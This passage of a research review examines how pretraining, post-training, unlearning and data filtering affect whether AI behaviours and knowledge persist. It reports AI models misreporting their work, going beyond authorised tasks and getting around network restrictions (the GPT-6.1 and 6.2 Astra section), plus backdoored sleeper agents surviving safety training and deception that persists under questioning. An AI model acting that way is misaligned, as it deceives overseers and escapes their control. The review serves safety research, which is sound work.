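The model that had read about misbehaving AI also ended up below the unfiltered baseline after post-training, though above the model with good examples. This doesn't fit well with the idea that models simply become what they read about. Tice and colleagues tentatively suggest that seeing bad behaviour early makes it easier for post-training to target. The documents also explained why the AI had rejected the other action, so the model may have learned to recognise both options, and post-training then only had to change which one it preferred. The result could also be due to chance, because pretraining took about 20,000 GPU-hours per model and the team could train each one only once.

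Timing seems to matter here too. When the researchers added the documents about misbehaving AI only near the end of pretraining, the increase in misalignment did last through post-training. In one test of adding good examples late, they trained the finished unfiltered base model on another billion tokens, half of them from documents about well-behaved AI. After post-training, its misalignment rate was only 2 percentage points higher than that of the model trained on such documents throughout, although it had been trained on about a tenth as many.

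Those late documents made up roughly 0.09 per cent of the model's training data, a share at which Lu and colleagues could no longer reliably detect protection, so no single share works as a general threshold. The documents closely matched the test questions, whereas the safety text had to protect a habit that SFT would teach later, which may be harder.

Askin and colleagues found that misaligned examples in pretraining can increase the misalignment caused by later retraining. In a small model trained on artificial sequences, retraining in one domain raised the rate of answers labelled misaligned in other domains. On the hardest task, the rate rose by about 7 percentage points when 32.5 per cent of the pretraining examples were misaligned, and by about 15 points when all of them were. On the easiest task, it rose by 15 to 18 points regardless of the share of misaligned examples.

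The wider spread on the hard task wasn't just a result of stronger retraining, because it also grew relative to the effect in the retrained domain itself, from 20 to 37 per cent. This needn't contradict the result from Tice and colleagues, who pushed their models towards good behaviour in post-training, while Askin and colleagues pushed theirs towards bad. Early exposure to bad behaviour might make a model easier to move in either direction. Good examples in pretraining don't seem to prevent this kind of spread, since Tice and colleagues found that theirs didn't protect against emergent misalignment.

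Lu and colleagues also cite work on model spec midtraining. A model spec is a developer's written account of how its models should behave. The method trains a model on artificial documents about the desired behaviour, after pretraining and before alignment fine-tuning, and can affect how the model generalises from that fine-tuning. But making the behaviour last may require different text from making it generalise well. Lu and colleagues' normative discourse included material from a model spec, yet it barely protected refusal.

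### Differences that appear one stage later

In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) asked whether a skill lasts longer if some of the relevant data is included in pretraining. In one experiment, they pretrained a model with 135 million weights on web text, trained it on text about music, and then fine-tuned it on chemistry. For some versions, they also mixed music text into the pretraining data.

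All versions trained on music text until they stopped improving, and by then they predicted it about equally well. After the chemistry stage, the versions that had seen more music during pretraining had forgotten less of it. A test between the music and chemistry stages would not have shown this difference.

Those versions had also seen more music text in total, so Feng and colleagues ran a second experiment in which every version saw each music text once, either in pretraining or in the music stage. Moving music text into pretraining made the model worse at music before the chemistry stage but better at it afterwards. They conclude that developers who want a skill to last should divide its data between pretraining and the later stage that teaches it. Early exposure also helped when the second or third stage taught the model to follow instructions, and in models with 1 billion weights. The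 experiments measured only how well the models predicted text, and the final stage was always ordinary fine-tuning, without DPO or RL.

To explain the result, Feng and colleagues analysed a two-layer network without nonlinearities. Each of its features behaves much like the two-weight network, so a feature with zero strength gets no gradient and stays at zero. The researchers assumed that some features respond only to the music data, while others are used in every task but need different settings for each. Without early exposure to the music data, the music features are still at zero when training on music begins. The network can then learn music only by changing the shared features, which later training on chemistry changes again.

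Suppose a music feature has strength β in the music data and music makes up a fraction α of pretraining. Its effective strength during pretraining is then

αβ

and the network learns it if this exceeds a threshold. With β = 20 and a threshold of 0.3, for example, 2 per cent of music text would be enough, because 0.02 × 20 = 0.4. The music stage can then strengthen this feature. Chemistry text never activates it, so the chemistry stage leaves it alone.

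The contrast would be less sharp in practice than in the theory, because real networks rarely have features at exactly zero. A small random value can grow, as it did when the balanced network slowly left its saddle. Without early exposure, a real model could still build the separate features, though probably late or weakly. The theory also assumes that the later task never uses the specialised features, which is plausible for music and chemistry but less so for refusal and helpfulness.

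### Why early exposure and late safety text are compatible

Feng and colleagues found that early exposure helps, where "early" means before the stage that teaches the skill. Lu and colleagues found that safety text must come last, but even the last safety text in their experiment comes before SFT, which teaches the model to refuse. That text therefore counts as early exposure by Feng and colleagues' definition, so the two findings are consistent.

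The experiments also differ in what followed the relevant text. Feng and colleagues mixed the music text into pretraining, so pretraining didn't end with a long stretch of unrelated text, whereas the copy that received safety text first then trained on 500 million tokens of web text alone. Together, the results suggest that developers should introduce relevant text before post-training and not follow it with a long stage of unrelated data.

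*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of starting points for interventions such as removing or rephrasing harmful text: the beginning of pretraining, 20 per cent of the way through, and 60 per cent of the way through. With ordinary text generation, one of the two later starts often produced the most robust model, especially after further fine-tuning on harmless data. Starting at the beginning worked better with a generation method that steers the model towards safe answers. The best time therefore depends partly on how developers will use the model.

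| Study | What the researchers compared | What lasted better |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | The same music text in pretraining, in the music stage, or divided between them | Some text in each stage |
| Lu and colleagues | The same safety text before or after 500 million tokens of web text | Safety text after the web text |
| Tice and colleagues | Text about well-behaved AI throughout pretraining, or a tenth as much at the end | Text throughout, by a small margin |
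| Sam and colleagues | Safety interventions starting at 0, 20 or 60 per cent of pretraining | Often a start at 20 or 60 per cent |

A direct test of timing would train three copies of a model on the same safety text. The first would see it in one block early in pretraining, the second in one block at the end, and the third spread throughout. All three would then get the same SFT, DPO and RL. If spreading the text worked as well as putting it last, developers would have more freedom in arranging their data.

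### The case of GPT-6.1 Astra

A recent decision at OpenAI shows why it matters which stage a problem comes from. In September 2026, the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests it behaved more deceptively than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported what it had done and went beyond its authorised tasks without asking. (An agent that got around its network restrictions during training on 20 September was a different model, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.)

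The model had also become less likely to give up on a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to make a model push through obstacles while keeping it within its permitted scope. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI planned to investigate the cause while "continuing to refine the underlying model". That phrase could mean returning to the pretrained base model and repeating the later training stages, or continuing to train the model that had failed.

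The first option would discard whatever post-training had added but keep any tendency from pretraining, while the second would start with both. Press coverage doesn't identify which stage caused the problem. OpenAI could find out by applying the same RL to two different base models and comparing the results.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Inaccurate reporting was also one of the reasons OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1,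 but it isn't clear whether GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 share a base, so this is not evidence that the fault passed from one to the other.

A developer deciding which checkpoint to build on could copy each candidate, give the copies the same short update, and measure how much honesty or refusal each one lost. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, 469 steps of DPO were enough to distinguish two copies that had looked alike. It is uncertain whether this test would work for a model like Astra, because they used only models with about a billion weights, and the web and safety copies of the 4-trillion-token checkpoint hardly differed after the same update.

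## Can a mechanism be removed or kept out?

A model that has stopped showing an ability may still contain most of the mechanism that produced it. Machine unlearning methods make a trained model lose chosen knowledge or abilities while keeping the rest. The developer usually supplies a forget set, with examples of what the model should lose, and a retain set, with examples of what it should keep. The simplest method, gradient ascent, moves the weights in the direction that makes the forget set less likely. Another common method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), pushes the model's activations on the forget set towards a random pattern while keeping its activations on the retain set where they were.

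If a method has really removed an ability, the model should need as much training to regain it as a model that never had it. Let T be the amount of further training that a model needs to reach a chosen level of the ability. Then

resistance = T(edited model) / T(model that never had the ability)

A resistance well below 1 means the method only suppressed the ability, while a resistance of about 1 means the ability was removed. Above 1, the edited model is harder to teach than one that never encountered the subject. Researchers usually obtain this comparison model by training from scratch on filtered data. T also depends on the training material, the step size and the chosen level, so a careful test tries several ways of retraining and reports the fastest.

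### Low scores can hide what remains

The speech recogniser that switched from German to French shows that scores alone aren't enough to tell whether a mechanism has been removed. It seemed to have forgotten German, but it relearned it faster than a model that had learned only French, with a resistance of about 0.86.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, applied unlearning to independent facts in language models, then fine-tuned the models on some of those facts and tested them on the rest. As the post *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM* explains, fine-tuning should make a model try to answer but can't supply the other facts, so any correct answers must come from the weights. For facts learned in pretraining, fine-tuning restored 88 per cent of the accuracy the models had before unlearning. It did not restore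 randomly generated birthdays that the researchers had taught the models through fine-tuning. Unlearning may therefore look more effective when researchers test it on facts they taught the model themselves.

In image classifiers, suppressed knowledge can return without any training on the forgotten examples. *From Dormant to Deleted* reports that accuracy on the forget set rose from around 50 per cent after unlearning to nearly 100 per cent after fine-tuning on the retain set alone. A classifier that had never seen the forget set stayed at 50 per cent.

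A model's failure to recover can also wrongly suggest that unlearning removed the knowledge. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B on hazardous-knowledge questions. The version treated with RMU regained 27 percentage points of accuracy, and one treated with a variant of RMU regained 30. Some other versions regained very little because unlearning had hardly changed them. General damage can also keep the gain small, because a damaged model learns any subject badly. A relearning test therefore needs a check that the model can still learn other things.

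### Sleeper agents

The best-known evidence that a behaviour can survive safety training is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave well unless the prompt contained a trigger, which could be innocuous. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the triggered behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training aimed at removing it. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers better, so they looked safe in tests but kept the behaviour.

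This persistence is expected if the trigger never appears during safety training. The circuit behind the triggered behaviour then stays inactive, so it contributes nothing to the loss and receives almost no gradient. Safety training could still damage the circuit by changing parts it shares with other behaviours, but only as a side effect.

The main objection is that the researchers installed the behaviour themselves. Their training gave it a sharp trigger and separated it clearly from everything else the model did. A deceptive tendency that developed unintentionally might depend on many of the model's ordinary abilities, which might make it easier for safety training to change. Or it might be harder to remove, as facts from pretraining were in Deeb and Roger's tests, although facts and behaviours may differ in this respect. *Sleeper Agents* also doesn't estimate how likely ordinary training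 is to produce such a behaviour.

Later evidence about behaviour that nobody planted is hard to compare with this. The same survey cites tests by Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deception, on an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4. After scheming, the model sometimes kept up its deception when the testers asked follow-up questions. The testers didn't retrain the model between questions, so the result shows only that deception can persist within a conversation. For a closer comparison, researchers could take a model with a behaviour that emerged unintentionally, apply safety training until the behaviour disappeared, and measure how quickly it returned.

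### Why hiding an ability is easier than building one

The asymmetry has a simple explanation in the two-weight network. The lopsided network, with weights (2.06, 0.49), copies its input. If a developer then trains it to output zero, the smaller weight falls to zero while the larger one barely moves, leaving weights of about (2, 0). A new network that starts at (0.001, 0.001) has never learned to copy, but it also outputs almost zero for every input.

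If someone then trains both networks to copy, the lopsided network's large weight gives its other weight a strong gradient, and its loss falls below 0.005 after about 0.55 units of time. The new network needs about 8 units because both its weights are tiny. The lopsided network therefore has a resistance of only about 0.07. Hiding its ability required changing only one of the two weights, and once the output was right, the gradient vanished and the other weight stayed large.

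How the network stored the ability also matters. Both weights of the balanced network at (1, 1) would shrink towards zero, and enough training would leave it as unprepared as the new one.

Real circuits have many more links. The wrappers found by Jain and colleagues and the way DPO bypasses toxicity suggest that later training often changes only a few of them. A model without the circuit has to build the missing links, and a partly built circuit may do little to reduce the loss. When the ability is mainly factual knowledge, the model usually already has the general machinery for recalling facts, but further training has to supply the facts.

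Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed the difference in language models. They trained a model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model, the oracle, on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle's output probabilities on both languages, until the two models behaved almost identically. When they next trained both models on Korean for up to 500 steps, the bilingual model learned it much faster.

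They also trained a randomly initialised network to imitate the oracle, and it relearned Korean about as slowly as the oracle. The two imitators had the same teacher and nearly the same outputs, so the difference in relearning speed must come from what their starting weights contained. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in models meant to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

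### Distilling an unlearned model into a new network

Developers who want to remove an ability rarely have an oracle, so Lee and colleagues used an unlearned model instead. They first suppressed the unwanted ability with an ordinary unlearning method, then trained a randomly initialised student to imitate the result. In the two-weight example, the suppressed network would be the teacher. It outputs zero, so training a student to imitate it would not push the student to develop the large weight hidden inside the teacher.

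The students relearned the forgotten subject much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases about as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. Distillation worked less well when the teacher was poor. RMU left one arithmetic teacher with 62 per cent accuracy on the operations it should keep and 6.8 per cent on those it should lose, while another unlearning method achieved 80 and 1.3 per cent. The RMU teacher's student was also less resistant to relearning.

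Training a new network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues tried damaging the unlearned model instead of replacing it. They set the student's starting weights to

θ(student) = (1 − α)θ(unlearned) + αβN

where N is random noise, α sets how much of the old network to discard, and β sets the strength of the noise. This is close to the shrink-and-perturb method that Ash and Adams used to restore a network's ability to generalise. Here the aim is to destroy hidden structure, and distillation then repairs the behaviour worth keeping. Larger values of α made relearning slower but the repair more expensive. At its strongest setting, the method matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data with 60 to 80 per cent of the computing, and the researchers had to label only 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data.

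Results from an ordinary pretrained model are more modest. With α = 0.25, the method slowed the relearning of hazardous knowledge in Gemma-2-2B, but the model scored 4.88 per cent lower on MMLU. Other methods involved a similar trade-off between resistance and general ability. Lee and colleagues suspect they stopped the repair too early, since they used only 0.015 per cent as much text as the original pretraining corpus.

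Methods that edit the existing model, which need less compute than retraining, are also improving. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), a new method resisted relearning better than several older ones but less well than retraining. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) updates each weight matrix as a whole instead of treating its entries separately. With one of the unlearning objectives tested, the edited model stayed close throughout relearning to a model trained only on the retain set. However, the relearning used only a tenth of the forget set, so a longer attempt might still reveal a difference between the two models. These results are evidence against the claim that editing a finished model can never remove anything.

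A developer can also plan for removal before training starts. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method that confines chosen knowledge to a part of the network that developers can switch off. When the part holding Harry Potter knowledge was off, the model relearned that material much like a model that had never seen it. A developer would have to delete the part before releasing the weights, because anyone with the weights could switch it back on.

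### Filtering the pretraining data

Filtering the relevant text out of pretraining avoids the problem of hidden mechanisms. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without text on biology that someone might misuse. Their filter first searched each document for terms from a list. One version discarded every document with at least two of the terms, about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents. In another, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final stage of training and restored some. Filtering took less than 1 per cent as much computing as training.

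The team tested knowledge with relatively harmless questions that stand in for dangerous expertise. Many were easy to guess, and choosing the longest answer was right 46 per cent of the time. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a separate test in which the model never saw the options together.

The filtered models substantially resisted fine-tuning on the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues report that this is more than ten times the resistance of the best safeguards added after training. Even fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's activations on harmful material, but it left the filtered models' scores on the biology questions unchanged.

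O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many, because someone who can run a hundred can usually run thousands. They think good training material may be harder to obtain than computing power. Earlier researchers had spent more than $200,000 building the datasets and tests that O'Brien's team used. The team also tried adding false documents about the filtered subject to make it even harder to learn, but this brought no convincing benefit. Training on the false documents often improved the models' scores, perhaps because it taught them enough about biology to guess better.

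Filtering out whole documents can miss harmful sentences in otherwise harmless ones. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, mention that GPT-2 picked up some French from short quotations in English documents. They therefore filtered individual tokens, aiming to remove medical knowledge while keeping other subjects, of which biology was the closest to medicine. One version of the filter let the model see the medical tokens but didn't train it to predict them. The other replaced them with a blank marker, so the model couldn't use them as context either.

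For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering did less harm to biology than document filtering. With token filtering, the largest model, which had 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text no better than a model trained on unfiltered data with about 1/7,000 of the computing. For document filtering, the factor was about 30. These factors measure how little the models learned in pretraining, and the gains in resistance to later fine-tuning were much smaller. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the models on medical text until they caught up with the unfiltered model. Compared with a model treated with RMU, the model with blanked-out tokens needed 13 times as many tokens, and the document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as many.

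### Pushing against a subject during pretraining

Even a well-filtered corpus teaches a model something about the missing subject, because some of it gets past the filter and related subjects overlap with it. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, therefore added active suppression to filtering. They removed the most medical documents, which made up 20 per cent of the corpus, and trained on the rest. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical part of what they had removed. In simplified form, that step is

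θ ← θ + cη ∇L(θ; medical text)

where η is the current step size and c sets the strength of suppression, usually 5. Unlike unlearning, this never lets the model finish building its medical knowledge before the developer intervenes.

They then fine-tuned each model on articles from PubMed, a medical database, and counted how many tokens it needed to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size:

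| Weights in the model | Filtering documents | Filtering tokens | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression | Resistance compared with document filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.16 million | 0.17 million | 0.39 million | 3 times |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million | 4 times |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million | 14 times |
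| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.23 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million | 20 times |

At every model size, more than twice as many tokens were needed after suppression as after filtering alone or after RMU. This advantage grew with model size, although the settings for the largest model were slightly different.

These models seem to meet the definition of resistance, because they look harder to teach than models that never had the ability. But the filtered models are an imperfect comparison, since some medical text probably remained in their corpus. Suppression may have partly cancelled what this text taught and partly created a separate obstacle to learning. Glarou and Jaggi haven't examined the networks' internals, so they can't say how much each effect contributed.

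The absolute amounts of fine-tuning are small. The largest suppressed model caught up after 2.09 million tokens, or 0.01 per cent of its pretraining. After further fine-tuning, the model trained with token filtering did about as well on medical questions as the suppressed one. Each model was also pretrained only once.

How long filtering appears to hold depends on how it is tested, which may explain why it held for 300 million tokens in one study and only 100,000 in the other. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether larger models could answer specialised questions, while Glarou and Jaggi tested whether theirs could predict medical text as well as a small unfiltered model. A model can get better at predicting articles by learning their vocabulary and style, long before it learns many facts.

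One of Glarou and Jaggi's comparisons shows again that a model's initial performance can be misleading. They normally kept separate running averages in the optimiser for ordinary training and for suppression. In a model with 113 million weights, sharing these averages made the medical loss rise more than 20 times as much during pretraining. But nearly all the extra loss disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning, and the resistance was about the same. It was 1.62 times that of filtering when the averages were shared, compared with 1.66 times when they were separate.

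Timing also mattered, as it did for the safety interventions that Sam and colleagues tested. When Glarou and Jaggi started suppression at the beginning of pretraining, resistance in the 521-million-weight model was 14 times that of filtering. Starting 60 per cent of the way through raised this to 16 times but did more harm to the model's performance in biology. The late start had a larger relative advantage in smaller models. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that a network must first represent medicine separately from related subjects, and that larger models may reach this point earlier.

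### Stopping a finished model from learning something new

Filtering and suppression require control over pretraining. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, try to protect a finished model against an ability it doesn't yet have. Their method relies on the gates in a model's feed-forward layers, which compute

SiLU(u) = u / (1 + e⁻ᵘ)

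from an input u. The slope of this function is 0.5 when u = 0 but only about −0.002 when u = −8. The gradient for the weights that feed a gate contains this slope as a factor, so training examples that produce a very negative u can hardly change those weights.

The method first trains a disposable copy of the model briefly on examples from the forbidden subject, and notes which gates receive higher inputs as a result. It then returns to the original model and trains it to keep the inputs to these gates below a negative threshold τ on the same examples. The penalty for each gate is

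max(0, u − τ)²

Other terms in the loss suppress forbidden answers and preserve ordinary performance.

To test prevention, the researchers used facts about fictional authors, which the models had never seen. The attacker trained either on the same facts the defender had used or on different facts about the same authors. The table gives the models' scores on the attacker's facts after five epochs of fine-tuning. A higher score means the model can complete an answer when given less of it.

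| Model | No defence | Sealed using different facts | Sealed using the same facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.3 | 12.4 | 8.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 19.4 | 19.9 | 9.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.6 | 18.0 | 8.9 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 6.7 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 26.4 | 21.8 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 90.9 | 92.9 | 45.1 |

When the defender already had the attacker's facts, sealing cut the scores by roughly half or more. When the facts differed, which is more realistic, it lowered the score by a third at best and not at all in two of the six models. Li and colleagues emphasise that sealing usually ranked first or second among the defences they tested, but those defences were weak, so even the best of them may offer little protection.

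There is also limited evidence that the gates closed. In Qwen3.5-2B, the average size of the slopes at the selected gates fell by only about 24 per cent on the defender's examples and 23 per cent on the attacker's. The sealed model started with a lower score than the comparison models, and the gap narrowed during fine-tuning, so Li and colleagues don't claim that it learned more slowly throughout.

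They also tested removal, using hazardous knowledge that a model already had. After only 150 steps of fine-tuning, the sealed model answered 34.1 per cent of the biology questions correctly, compared with 65.4 per cent for the undefended model and 34.8 per cent for one treated with RMU. The tests suggest that sealing gives some protection against material the defender can anticipate, but they don't show that a developer can keep a model from learning a whole subject.

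### What these methods cost and what they miss

Every method that removes a subject risks harming performance on related subjects. In the largest suppressed model in *DETER*, the loss on medical questions rose about seven times as much as the loss on biology questions, compared with about three times for filtering alone. Suppression was therefore more selective, but it also left the biology loss somewhat higher than filtering did. Filtering has a practical drawback too, because a developer who discovers a dangerous subject after pretraining has to repeat the run, whereas distillation can start from the finished model.

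Keeping knowledge out of the weights doesn't stop a model from using the same information in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models passages that contained the answers to biology questions, and the models answered well. Adding circuit breaking mostly prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the models were also fine-tuned further. A company that keeps its weights private could make use of this weakness by giving only trusted users access to a database on the filtered subject.

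Filtering also works less reliably on tendencies than on facts. O'Brien and colleagues cite studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers after safety training. They suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents, while a tendency such as toxicity doesn't depend on such knowledge and can emerge from much more ordinary text. A model may also need to recognise a kind of behaviour to learn to avoid it. In Rathi and Radford's work on medicine, however, token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did, probably because they only had to distinguish familiar subjects from unfamiliar ones.

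Filtering pretraining data can affect a model's tendencies as well as the facts it learns. In an experiment by Tice and colleagues, removing most text about AI from pretraining reduced misaligned choices.

Abilities that follow from general skill are probably the hardest to keep out. A model that knows two ordinary operations can sometimes learn through RL to combine them, even if no training document shows the combination. Computer security may be an important case. A filter can remove descriptions of known attacks, but a model that can find and fix bugs already has much of the skill needed to exploit them, and removing that skill would also make it a worse programmer.
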